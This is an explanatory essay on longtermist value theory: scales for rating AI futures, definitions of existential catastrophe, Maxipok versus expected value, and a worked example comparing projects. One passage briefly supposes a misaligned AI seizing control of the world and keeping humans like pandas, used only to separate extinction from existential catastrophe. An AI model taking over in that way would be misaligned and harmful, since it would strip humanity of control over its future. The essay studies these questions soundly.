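# What counts as a good enough AI future, and how the answer changes strategic priorities

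## How the value of a future is measured, and where people draw the line

Researchers who study the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what counts as a good enough future with AI. Much of the disagreement is ethical. Two people who agree on every forecast can still disagree about whether a given future is a success, because one compares it with the end of humanity and the other with the best future humanity could have achieved.

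The choice of comparison matters if there are plausible futures between the best and worst outcomes, such as a happy society that never spreads beyond one star, or a vast and rich one that mistreats most of the minds in it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a different view that is common among people who expect AI far smarter than humans. They think outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing, and that which one humanity gets depends on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. On this view, the choice of comparison hardly matters, because any line between the two outcomes would sort futures the same way.

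Three standards of success recur in the debate. Some people count a future as good enough if it avoids existential catastrophe, which is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Others require a future to reach a stated fraction of the value of the best future humanity could realistically have had. A third group wants above all to avoid suffering on a vast scale, because such suffering could make a future worse than no future at all.

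### The scale from 0 to 1

Comparing these standards requires a common scale, and Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* provides one, on which extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. Extinction here means the end of Earth-originating intelligent life with no morally valuable successor. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so a well-informed forecaster would see about a one in ten thousand chance of a better one.

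Gambles fill in the rest. Take some future F, and find the probability p at which a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future B with probability p and extinction E otherwise. That probability is the value of F:

v(F) = p exactly when F ~ (p chance of B, 1 − p chance of E)

where "~" means "is exactly as good as".

Forethought's main test case is an imagined future called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it if they choose, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, science continues without endangering anyone, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. Valuing this future at 0.5 means judging that a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between the best feasible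 future and extinction. Someone who thinks the guarantee is better than the coin toss values common-sense utopia above 0.5.

Most people's first reaction is that the guarantee is far better. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) reports an extreme form of this intuition, which is that no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with painless extinction otherwise, would beat a guarantee of common-sense utopia. But refusing that gamble only commits a person to placing common-sense utopia above 0.001. Placing it above 0.5 means also refusing the coin toss, where the chance of the best feasible future is five hundred times larger.

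Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well will arrive at a very different number. Forethought estimates that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, containing about 10²² stars. On this view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one twenty-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, and a utopia around a single star would achieve about 10⁻²² of it. A future's score on this scale therefore depends on the moral view used to judge it as well as on the future itself.

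A person can also call a gamble better without recommending it. Forethought asks which prospect one should hope for, and someone could hope for the coin toss while thinking it very wrong to impose such a risk on others.

Awful futures, the ones worse than extinction, have values below 0. Suppose a gamble that gives the best feasible future with probability q, and an awful future otherwise, is exactly as good as extinction. Since extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1, the awful future is worth −q/(1 − q). If the gamble matches extinction at even odds, the awful future's value is −1. If matching extinction takes a 99.99% chance of the best feasible future, the value is about −10,000. Forethought uses both figures for the worst feasible future when illustrating different moral views. The scale has no lower limit, which matters a good deal to anyone whose standard is avoiding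 awful futures.

This way of measuring value works only for moral views that satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, in the form John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave them. Such a view must rank any two prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Its rankings must be transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They must satisfy independence, which means that mixing the same third prospect into two options in the same proportion never reverses their order. They must also be continuous, which guarantees that at some probability p, the gamble and the sure thing are equally good.

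Not everyone accepts these axioms as a description of moral value. Some people hold that certain futures are incomparable, and some reject the idea that futures have any impartial goodness to rank. Forethought sets these views aside without calling them unreasonable. But a person who cannot say whether common-sense utopia is better or worse than a 30% chance of the best feasible future, or than a 70% chance, cannot assign that utopia a single value and may be unable to say which side of a cut-off it falls on. The axioms are compatible with views on which consequences are not all that matters, because ranking outcomes does not imply a duty to bring about the best one.

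### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Writers on AI risk sometimes use "extinction" for several different events. A single story, varied a little, is enough to pull them apart.

Whether humans go extinct does not settle whether an existential catastrophe has occurred. Suppose a misaligned AI takes control of the world and builds a technologically advanced civilisation of machines that feel nothing and produce nothing of worth. It keeps some humans alive, which Forethought compares to how humans have kept giant pandas. This is an existential catastrophe even though humans survive, because humanity has permanently lost nearly everything it could have become. If the AI kills everyone instead, the loss is about as great, though a literal-minded reader could deny that Earth-originating intelligence has ended, since the machines are intelligent and originated on Earth. If the machines that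 replace humanity are conscious and lead excellent lives, humans are still extinct, but from an impartial standpoint there may have been no existential catastrophe.

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes the same separation by testing definitions. She rejects "the extinction of the human species" as a definition of existential catastrophe for two reasons. Every species must end eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe, so only a premature end would be catastrophic. A successor with intelligence and sentience could also carry on what made humans matter. Greaves allows that even a non-sentient AI might be an adequate successor if it went on to create large numbers of beings with high welfare. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), takes a similar view. *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes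 him as saying that "humanity", in his definition, should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

The future's value need not be 0 even if every human dies. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) judges it more likely than not that other life on Earth would eventually develop a civilisation if only humans died out, so a pandemic that spared other species would leave some of the expected value. The paper also considers it very unlikely that the value of the future after an AI takeover would be exactly 0. It could even be negative, because machines that spread worthless structures through space might displace alien civilisations that would have used the same resources well.

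### How much loss is "drastic"?

Extinction is at least a fairly sharp idea. The rest of the definition of existential catastrophe is much less so. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk", wrote in 2002 of outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, as *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* records. His later wording is "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's version is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Neither formula contains a number. Bostrom's term for success, an "OK outcome", inherits the gap, because an OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. (The term comes from Maxipok, his rule of thumb for altruists.)

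Greaves argues that the first obstacle is the word "potential." If it means the value of the best future that remains possible, it may never fall, since almost nothing becomes strictly impossible. In Greaves's example, a global dictatorship will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. The best future is still possible, yet most people would want to call the takeover an existential catastrophe. If "potential" instead means how well things would go if humanity followed the best available policy, the definition leaves out the cases that worry people, such as a lasting dictatorship, because in those cases humanity doesn't follow that policy. The remaining option is expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

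On the definition Greaves ends up preferring, an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it "brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction" of what humanity's future was expected to be worth. Leaving permanence aside, an event C qualifies if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X])

where X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity and α is the "large fraction". Greaves suggests 90% for α, adds that 50% would also be reasonable, and counts the vagueness as a virtue, since the concept is itself vague in the same way.

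The choice of α can decide whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe. Forethought at one point uses an 80% chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century and an expected value of 0.1 if it does, which makes the expected value of the future 0.08. Suppose some event then settles humanity permanently into a future worth 0.02. That loss of three quarters of the expected value is an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, but not if α is 90%.

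"Brings about" also needs care, because an event can lower people's estimate of the future's value without causing any loss. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, a fact known only to its inner circle. When everyone else finds out years later, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the takeover caused the loss, not the discovery. Greaves therefore reads "given C" causally, to mean how things would go if C happened rather than what an observer would conclude from learning of C.

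Greaves acknowledges a deeper limit. The formula judges how bad an event is by comparing it with extinction, so it picks out terrible events only if premature extinction is itself terrible. People who give strong priority to reducing suffering, or who think humanity does more harm to other animals than it does good, may doubt that. They would need a different standard of comparison, and Greaves leaves open what it should be.

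### Published cut-offs

Forethought defines its thresholds numerically, while Bostrom and Ord describe theirs in words. It calls a future near-zero if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of 0, and offers this as a precise version of how people already use "existential catastrophe". It calls a future mostly-great if it has at least 50% of the value of a best feasible future, and near-best, or a "eutopia", if it has at least 90%.

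The AI alignment researcher Nate Soares published a different set of classes in 2022, crediting many of the distinctions to his colleague Rob Bensinger. He gives a percentage only for the top class, and distinguishes the others by describing what might fill the part of the universe that humanity could reach.

| Source | What a future must do to fall in the class | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, "OK outcome" | Avoid premature extinction and any permanent, drastic destruction of potential | No figure |
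| Ord | Avoid the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | No figure |
| Forethought, survival | Be more than 0.1 percentage points from zero | Above 0.001 |
| Forethought, mostly-great | Achieve at least half the value of a best feasible future | 0.5 |
| Forethought, near-best | Achieve at least nine tenths of it | 0.9 |
| Soares, strong utopia | Realise at least 95% of the future's potential value | 0.95 |
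| Soares, weak utopia | Lose more than 5%, but at least match a reachable universe full of glorious, merely human civilisations | No figure |
| Soares, pretty good | At least match a reachable universe full of lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | No figure |
| Soares, conscious or unconscious "meh" | Be no worse than an empty universe, with or without much conscious experience | 0 or a little more |
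| Soares, weak dystopia | Be worse than an empty universe | Below 0 |
| Soares, strong dystopia | Be about as bad as physically possible | Far below 0 |

The percentages are not perfectly comparable, because Soares measures against the future's full potential and Forethought against the 99.99th percentile, but they still differ widely. The future worth 0.02 has twenty times the value needed to reach Forethought's survival line, but only one twenty-fifth of the value needed to reach its mostly-great line.

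If value grows in proportion to resources, common-sense utopia scores even lower, at around 10⁻²², which is well within the near-zero band. By Forethought's survival line, a humanity that settled into it permanently would therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe. In Soares's terms, it would be a "conscious meh". Few people who say they want humanity to survive have this standard in mind, and the result suggests that even the most modest-sounding standard depends on a contested view of what is valuable.

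Taken literally, the survival threshold of "more than 0.1 percentage points from zero" also includes futures far below zero, so a future full of suffering would count as survival. This is one reason some people want a separate standard for awful fates. Forethought notices the problem in the case of an AI takeover that displaces aliens, and for that case it proposes measuring value from a different baseline, a takeover by non-sentient machines with some worthless goal.

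Soares's estimates show how much the judgment of a future can depend on where someone draws the line. He considered a scenario in which humanity never builds superintelligence and never falls to aliens. His off-the-cuff odds for the seven classes, from strong utopia down to strong dystopia, were 10 : 50 : 2 : 5 : 5 : 1 : about 0. That works out to a 14% chance of strong utopia and an 82% chance of weak utopia or better. Someone content with weak utopia might gladly take those odds, but Soares called the scenario a huge tragedy relative to how good the future could be.

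## How moving the line changes which work looks best: a worked example

To choose between projects, we need a decision rule as well as a line between success and failure. The threshold rule is to maximise the probability that the future's value reaches some level t. Maxipok is a threshold rule where t separates an OK outcome from an existential catastrophe. The expected-value rule is to maximise the expected value of the future.

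Under the threshold rule, a change counts only if it moves a future across t. If t is 0.5, raising a future from 0.05 to 0.45 counts for nothing, while raising one from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as much as raising one from 0 to 1.

The two rules always agree if the future can have only two levels of value, one on each side of t, because raising the probability of the higher level is then the only way to raise expected value. This is close to Dichotomy, the claim that possible futures cluster near zero or near one very high value. Forethought gets from Dichotomy to Maxipok by also assuming that people can change the odds between the clusters, and that movement within a cluster matters very little compared with movement between them.

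A looser condition is sometimes enough. As *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* points out, the chance of survival is a good guide to expected value if the value of the future given survival is much the same whichever project one chooses. Forethought's formula shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and count catastrophe as worth 0. Then a project changes expected value by

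(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old)

Forethought calls (P_new − P_old) × K_old the project's existential impact and P_new × (K_new − K_old) its trajectory impact. Someone following Maxipok considers only existential impact, which can lead to the worse choice. In Forethought's example, governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarianism would lower the value of all future civilisation by 5%. If K_old is 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, so the world government makes things worse by 0.04. Someone following Maxipok would still form it, because its existential impact is positive.

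Bostrom offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so one such case doesn't refute it. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of Forethought's argument, makes this point and says the rule should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow. Another commenter adds that rival powers could agree more easily on not ending the world than on which values to lock in. Both are practical reasons to use a threshold even if expected value is what ultimately matters.

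### Three projects and seven ways to score them

This example is made up, and its probabilities are not forecasts. Suppose the future can take only four forms: an awful future, extinction, "thin survival" and a near-best future. In thin survival, humanity lasts but never comes close to the best it could have achieved. For simplicity, a near-best future has a value of 1.

Three projects cost the same. Project A cuts the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points and raises the chances of the other outcomes in proportion to their current size. Project B moves 1 percentage point of probability from thin survival to a near-best future. Project C moves half a percentage point from awful futures to thin survival.

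| Outcome | Chance now | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awful | 2% | 2.05% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Extinction | 18% | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| Thin survival | 70% | 71.71% | 69% | 70.5% |
| Near-best | 10% | 10.24% | 11% | 10% |

The threshold scores in the next table are changes in the chance of success, in percentage points. The expected-value scores are in hundredths of the value of a best feasible future. On the linear view, for instance, A raises the chance of an awful future (valued at −1) by about 0.05 points, of thin survival (valued at 0.05) by 1.71 points, and of a near-best future (valued at 1) by 0.24 points, so its expected-value score is 0.28.

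| Standard | A | B | C | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: no extinction | +2.00 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Threshold: no awful future | −0.05 | 0 | +0.50 | C |
| Threshold: half of attainable value, thin survival worth 0.05 | +0.24 | +1.00 | 0 | B |
| Threshold: half of attainable value, thin survival worth 0.7 | +1.95 | 0 | +0.50 | A |
| Expected value, linear: awful −1, thin 0.05 | +0.28 | +0.95 | +0.53 | B |
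| Expected value, ceiling and floor: awful −1, thin 0.7 | +1.39 | +0.30 | +0.85 | A |
| Expected value, ceiling and no floor: awful −100, thin 0.7 | −3.44 | +0.30 | +50.35 | C |

Each project ranks first under at least two of the standards, even though the estimates of how likely each outcome is and what each project would do stay the same.

The two half-value rows use the same cut-off but rank the projects differently. If value has a low ceiling, thin survival might be worth 0.7, which is above the line. Almost every future that avoids extinction then passes, so requiring half of attainable value is nearly the same as requiring survival. The difference is that awful futures pass the extinction line but fail the half-value line. If they failed both, the survival row would also be +1.95, 0 and +0.50.

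A person who wants "at least half of what was possible" still needs to know how much thin survival is worth before choosing which work to support. Under the threshold rule, B ranks first if thin survival is worth 0.49 but scores nothing if it is worth 0.51. The ranking also switches under the expected-value rule, but the scores change gradually. With awful futures at −1, B ranks first while thin survival is worth less than about 0.30, and A ranks first above that. If thin survival is worth 0.4, the two rules disagree, because A adds more expected value but B does more to raise the chance of a future above the halfway line.

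Project C's rank depends on how bad awful futures are. It doesn't rank first under either expected-value standard in the table when an awful future is valued at −1. It overtakes both rivals once an awful future is about twice as bad as the best feasible future is good, which is far less extreme than −100, and this holds whether thin survival is worth 0.05 or 0.7.

A's score is negative because the expected value of the whole future, on the view with a ceiling and no floor, is −1.41. A spreads its 2 points in proportion, so every outcome other than extinction, good or bad, becomes slightly more likely. This multiplies the expected value by 84/82, or about 1.024, which makes it more negative. On the expected-value rule, reducing the risk of extinction is worth doing only if one expects the future to be better than nothing.

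The choice also depends on how much each project achieves for its cost. On the linear view, moving 1 percentage point of probability to a near-best future is worth as much as cutting extinction risk by 6.8 points, so someone who thought survival work was ten times easier per point could still favour A. With a ceiling and a floor, the same move is worth as much as cutting extinction risk by only 0.43 points.

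*The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) uses a model that leans toward the same work as the linear row. The model assumes a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future, valued at 1. Every other surviving future is valued at 0.01. Survival therefore has an average value of 0.109, so the 10% risk of extinction lowers expected value by only 0.0109. Bentham's Bulldog equates that loss with a 1.9-point fall in the odds of a near-best future, but the model's inputs give about 1.2 points, which strengthens the argument.

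### Three shapes for the future's value

People usually have in mind a rough sense of how likely futures at each level of value are, rather than four separate outcomes. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* (OscarD, 2024) draws three such distributions to show how each supports a different priority.

In one drawing, very bad futures have a significant chance, so making them less likely or less bad looks very valuable, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between extinction and good futures. In another, bad futures are very unlikely but good ones vary enormously in value, so turning moderately good futures into astronomically good ones can be worth more than preventing extinction. The last drawing has a large chance of near-term extinction, a large chance of a good future, and almost no chance of an extremely good or extremely bad one. Survival is the priority in that case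 because the futures it leads to are all similar in value.

To fit huge positive and negative values on one page, OscarD plots arcsinh(V) on the horizontal axis instead of the value V. This is close to V when V is small, and grows like a logarithm when V is large. A value of 1,000 is plotted at 7.6 and a value of 1,000,000 at 14.5, so the step from 1,000 to 1,000,000 looks slightly shorter than the step from 0 to 1,000, even though it is worth 999 times as much. A reader who judges the drawings by eye will therefore underrate work on both the best and the worst futures.

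OscarD thinks people disagree about the shape partly because their forecasts differ and partly because their ethics do. In the worked example, changing only the ethical view is enough to change the shape. Under the linear view, the four outcomes look something like the drawing with wide variation among good futures. Adding a ceiling and a floor brings the values of the surviving futures closer together, as in the drawing that favours survival. Keeping the ceiling but removing the floor gives the drawing dominated by very bad futures. OscarD has not come across strong arguments for any particular shape and suspects that people rely heavily on intuition.

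The drawings also leave out what anyone can do about each risk. Nathan Barnard objected in a comment that a high risk of extinction isn't in itself a reason to work on extinction, since it also lowers the value of the future one would be saving. The case for that work depends on how far it can reduce the risk. OscarD accepted that bigger risks aren't always easier to reduce, but thought they usually were.

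### The future as an area under a curve

A distribution of value says nothing about how a project would change the future over time. For that, Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, draws a curve of v(t), the value humanity achieves per year at time t, from now (time 0) until humanity's end at time τ. The value of the future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

Here v̄ is the average value per year. A project is worth the area between the old curve and the new one. Ord works out that area for several simple changes, using δ for a small amount and γ for a factor slightly above 1.

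| Change | What happens to the curve | Approximate value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Every level of value arrives δ years sooner | (v_τ − v₀) × δ |
| Speed-up | Progress runs γ times as fast from now on | (v_τ − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Gain | Every year is better by a fixed amount δ | δ × τ |
| Enhancement | Every year is better by a factor γ | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ |
| Lower near-term existential risk | The chance of survival rises by a factor γ | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ |

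In the table, v₀ is value per year now and v_τ is value per year at the end. The entries for advancements and speed-ups assume that the end comes at a fixed date, such as when the sun burns out. If humanity is going to destroy itself with some dangerous technology, faster progress may make that happen sooner. In that case, an advancement adds nothing at the end of the curve to replace the years it skips at the start, so its value becomes −v₀ × δ.

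The last two rows have the same formula. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies that chance by 1.0125, which is worth as much as making every year of humanity's future 1.25% better. When we compare a risk-reducing project with an enhancement, the length of the future cancels out, and the one with the larger factor is worth more.

Advancements look much weaker by comparison, because their value does not grow with the length of the future. In a future that lasts a million years, mostly at a high plateau, bringing all progress forward by a year is roughly as good as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. Ord thinks raising the chance of survival by that much is much easier to achieve.

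In the worked example, this gives A a factor of 1.024 whatever one thinks thin survival is worth. The factor for B is 1.083 on the linear view but only 1.005 with a ceiling and a floor. B must also be a true enhancement, meaning one that would never have happened otherwise. A better set of values that humanity would have adopted a century later anyway is only a temporary improvement. Extinction easily meets this condition because it can't be reversed.

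Ord's framework only suits moral views on which value can be assigned to particular times and added up. It can accommodate views on which extra people matter less as the population at one time grows, but not views on which they matter less as the number who ever live grows. It therefore can't accommodate a ceiling on the total value of all history. Ord also treats near-term risk as if it all occurred at once, and leaves a full treatment of uncertainty for later work.

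### Where averted extinctions lead

The example assumes that Project A spreads the probability it takes from extinction evenly over all other outcomes. Vasco Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, thinks that most of it would go to worlds only slightly better than those in which humans die out soon. For example, the world most similar to one where the last human dies in 2049 is one where the last human dies in 2050.

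As an illustration, Grilo supposes that the change in a world's probability shrinks exponentially with its value v. That world then contributes v × e^(−v) to the gain in expected value, which is practically nothing when v is astronomical. As evidence, Grilo points to global health programmes and similar work, whose measurable effects fade over time.

OscarD replied that an even spread over all other futures is the natural starting point and that departing from it requires specific arguments. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt tested the objection with an imaginary risk that has a 1% chance of ending the universe immediately and otherwise changes nothing. This risk lowers the expected value of the future by 1%, so removing it restores that 1%, including the share from the very best worlds. Grilo agreed, but said that removing such a risk would be practically impossible, and that when risks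 are spread over time, a project would tend to produce small, gradual improvements.

Cotton-Barratt then asked why the same reasoning would not show that medical care during birth can barely affect life expectancy. Birth takes up about 0.0001% of a life, yet surviving it can add decades. Grilo answered that the proportions are far more extreme for extinction. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the benefit should fade. Health programmes are weak evidence about extinction because people can recover from missing a health programme but not from extinction.

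The objection is still partly right, as Cotton-Barratt accepts, because averting extinction sometimes only postpones it. If that were true of half the extinctions A averts, all of A's scores would halve. With a ceiling and a floor, its expected-value score would fall from 1.39 to 0.70, below C's 0.85, so the ranking can depend on how dangerous the world remains after an extinction is averted.

In *Supplement*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) raises a different doubt, about how good the surviving worlds would be. A world that needed saving is probably badly run in other ways. In his example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an expected value of 0.19 if it survives, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an expected value of 0.01. Learning that only a successful intervention prevented a catastrophe raises the probability of the badly run world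 to 95%. The expected value given survival then falls from 0.10 to 0.019, so the rescue is worth about a fifth of what it seemed.

There is also an argument in the other direction. If a given amount of computing can yield far more capability than people now think, AI takeover is more likely, but the same computing could also produce more value. The worlds where takeover is most likely might therefore also have the most to gain from preventing it. MacAskill finds this argument less convincing but calls the question debatable.

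How much it matters which futures A's points go to depends on the moral view. Suppose all of A's 2 points went to thin survival and none to near-best futures. A's score would drop from 0.28 to 0.10 on the linear view, but rise from 1.39 to 1.40 on the view with a ceiling and a floor.

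## The case for survival as the standard

Bostrom's case for putting survival first began with *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which calculated what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about 10¹³ stars. The energy of one star might power a computer that performs 10⁴² operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, so each star could support around 10²⁵ simulated people at once. On these figures, every second of delay means about 10²⁹ fewer human lives. For readers who doubt that minds can run on computers, Bostrom repeated the calculation with ten billion biological people around each star and still found a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

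Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", even though figures like these seem to favor speeding up technology above all else. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people today can cause or prevent last years or decades. If humanity could use the stars for a little over a billion years, raising the probability that it ever does so by one percentage point is worth more than avoiding a delay of ten million years.

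Someone can accept this reasoning without being a strict utilitarian. It works on any view that gives a happy life the same weight however many others there are and doesn't discount the future. It can even work if this is true of only one significant part of what is valuable.

The argument does require counting lives that never begin as a loss. Bostrom also considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. On that view, extinction in 2003 would have been a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, because it would have cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives. Preventing it would be one priority among several. If people now alive might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction becomes far worse for them, but so does delay, because some of them will die of old age before it happens.

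In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom proposed Maxipok for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and called it at best a rule of thumb. His earlier argument doesn't fully support this rule, because he had compared making a settled universe more likely with making it arrive sooner. He had assumed that the people in it would have worthwhile lives, without considering how much better those lives could be. But making a billion-year future 1% better would also justify about ten million years of delay.

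### Why two clusters would be enough

Dichotomy would close this gap. It is the claim that futures fall into two clusters, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, adds the condition that nothing anyone does can move the future outside them. Bostrom accepted that something like this mattered. In a 2013 comment that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he wrote that existential risk is most useful as a concept when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and less useful when many plausible scenarios vary continuously in how good they are.

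MacAskill and Assadi argue against a precise version of Maxipok, which holds that in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible gain in expected value might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. If this version were true, someone could ignore trajectory impact and lose very little.

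Their strong world government is a counterexample because it removes a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently reduces the future's value by 5%, which lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Removing a 1% risk justifies a permanent loss of at most 1% of the future's value. If the bioweapons had posed a 10% risk, the same government would have raised expected value from 0.90 to 0.95. Giving up some of the future's value for safety can therefore be justified, but that depends on the size of the loss, which Maxipok ignores unless the loss is large enough to be an existential catastrophe itself.

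If Dichotomy were true, nobody would face that choice, because a stable future 5% worse than the best would either be impossible or differ too little from the best to matter. Someone might believe Dichotomy for three main reasons. Surviving civilisations might converge on something near the best. Value might have a ceiling that most of them would reach. Or the best uses of resources might be so much better than any others that a future without them is worth almost nothing by comparison.

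### The extremity of the best

Forethought uses the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be the computing hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. If a future civilisation does not set out to produce valorium, the argument goes, it will almost certainly produce something orders of magnitude less valuable, so its future will be close to worthless compared with one full of valorium.

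The premise is that the best uses of resources produce far more value than almost all other likely uses, which Forethought calls the extremity of the best. The test covers the ways future civilisations are likely to use resources, excluding harmful uses and those near the top. The premise is true if the remaining uses produce, on average, less than a thousandth of the value per unit of resources that the best uses achieve. This condition is demanding because if even 1% of the remaining uses were a fifth as good as the best, the average across all the remaining uses would be at least 0.002 of the best, twice the limit.

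Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but this doesn't show that almost everything a civilisation makes will be worthless, so it doesn't support the premise. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, and General Motors still makes working cars. The premise has to be judged by what civilisations are likely to do, and some of them will be trying to do good.

If the value of different uses has a heavy tail, extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. But the best use could be ten times or ten thousand times better than the rest, depending on how heavy the tail is and where it stops. The tail must stop somewhere, at least if value comes from conscious experience and experience comes from computation, because a given amount of matter and energy can only do so much computing.

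If pleasure is what matters, people's experiences provide some evidence about the tail. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness he felt with his epilepsy. If we take him literally and count a few seconds as three, each of those seconds was worth about a hundred million ordinary ones.

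Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, looked for this pattern in a less exceptional group. They hypothesize that human pleasure and pain span at least two orders of magnitude. In a pilot survey, they asked 97 adults to compare the most intense pleasures and pains they could remember with the second most intense. More than half reported that the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second, and many gave much higher ratios. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the support for their hypothesis tentative, and the survey is even weaker evidence that the best use of resources is far better than the others. The respondents were estimating from memory, and even a hundredfold range between the mildest and strongest human experiences is much smaller than a thousandfold gap between the best use of resources and the average of the others.

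Research on perception suggests a lighter tail. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference a person can detect between two stimuli grows in proportion to their intensity:

ΔI = k × I

where I is the intensity, ΔI is the smallest detectable difference and k is a constant. If someone can just tell 100 grams from 102, they will need 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. Gustav Fechner concluded that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each tenfold increase in the stimulus adds the same amount to the feeling. There are signs that pleasant feelings work this way too. If they do, putting more and more into a pleasure brings rapidly diminishing returns.

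This evidence is also less direct than it looks. *Weber's Law as the emergent phenomenon of choices based on global inhibition* recounts that the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt took Weber's law to describe the judgments people make when they compare sensations. If Wundt was right, the law may be little evidence of how strong the sensations themselves are. Even on Fechner's reading, a logarithmic law within each kind of experience is compatible with huge differences between kinds. In Forethought's example, a parent's joy at holding a new baby could be vastly greater than the pleasure of ice cream, even though having twins would not double that joy.

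Another approach is to ask which of two ten-year periods people would choose. The first is continuously as good as the best experiences of their lives. The second starts with three days of the best experience possible and is neutral after that. Three days is about one twelve-hundredth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first period values the best possible experience at less than about 1,200 times the best they have known. MacAskill and Assadi think most people would prefer the first, or at least find the choice unclear, but they allow that we may be bad at imagining what we'd be turning down.

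Evolution gives some reason to think that our worst pains are more intense than our best joys. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes, by being eaten, but nothing can improve those chances as much in so short a time. Natural selection therefore favored the capacity for terrible pain more than the capacity for overwhelming joy. Beings with a different history might be capable of joys as intense as the worst human pains, which would make our best moments a poor guide to what is possible.

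Theories that value something other than pleasure make the question even harder. If what matters is satisfying preferences, a being might want some wonderful life far more than it wants the best human lives of today. This could be because it would get far more satisfaction from the wonderful life than we would, or because it would get less from a good human life than we do. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which seems right given such thin evidence.

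Forethought points out that if a small chance that the premise is true is enough, because far more would be at stake if it were, then the same reasoning favors ever more extreme views. Suppose the best use is 1,000 times better than ordinary uses on one view and 100,000 times better on another. The stakes are a hundred times higher on the second view, and it is hard to justify being a hundred times less confident in it when we know so little. The same applies to even more extreme views, until the expected value of the best use exceeds any finite number.

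Even people who accept that the best is extreme may not favour work on extinction. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, gave an example in a written debate that Toby Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, hosted on the Effective Altruism Forum. John expects a spacefaring civilisation to use most of the universe's energy on copies of human minds and on digital slaves, and to achieve about 0.0001% of the value it could. He calculates that a 1% greater chance of using 1% of the universe ideally would be a hundred times as valuable as avoiding extinction. On his view, almost every future in which humanity survives is in the lower cluster, so even a strict follower of Maxipok would have to work mainly on what our descendants value. (In practice, John spends more resources on extinction risk, partly because he would rather not die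 in his 30s.)

### If different groups divide up space

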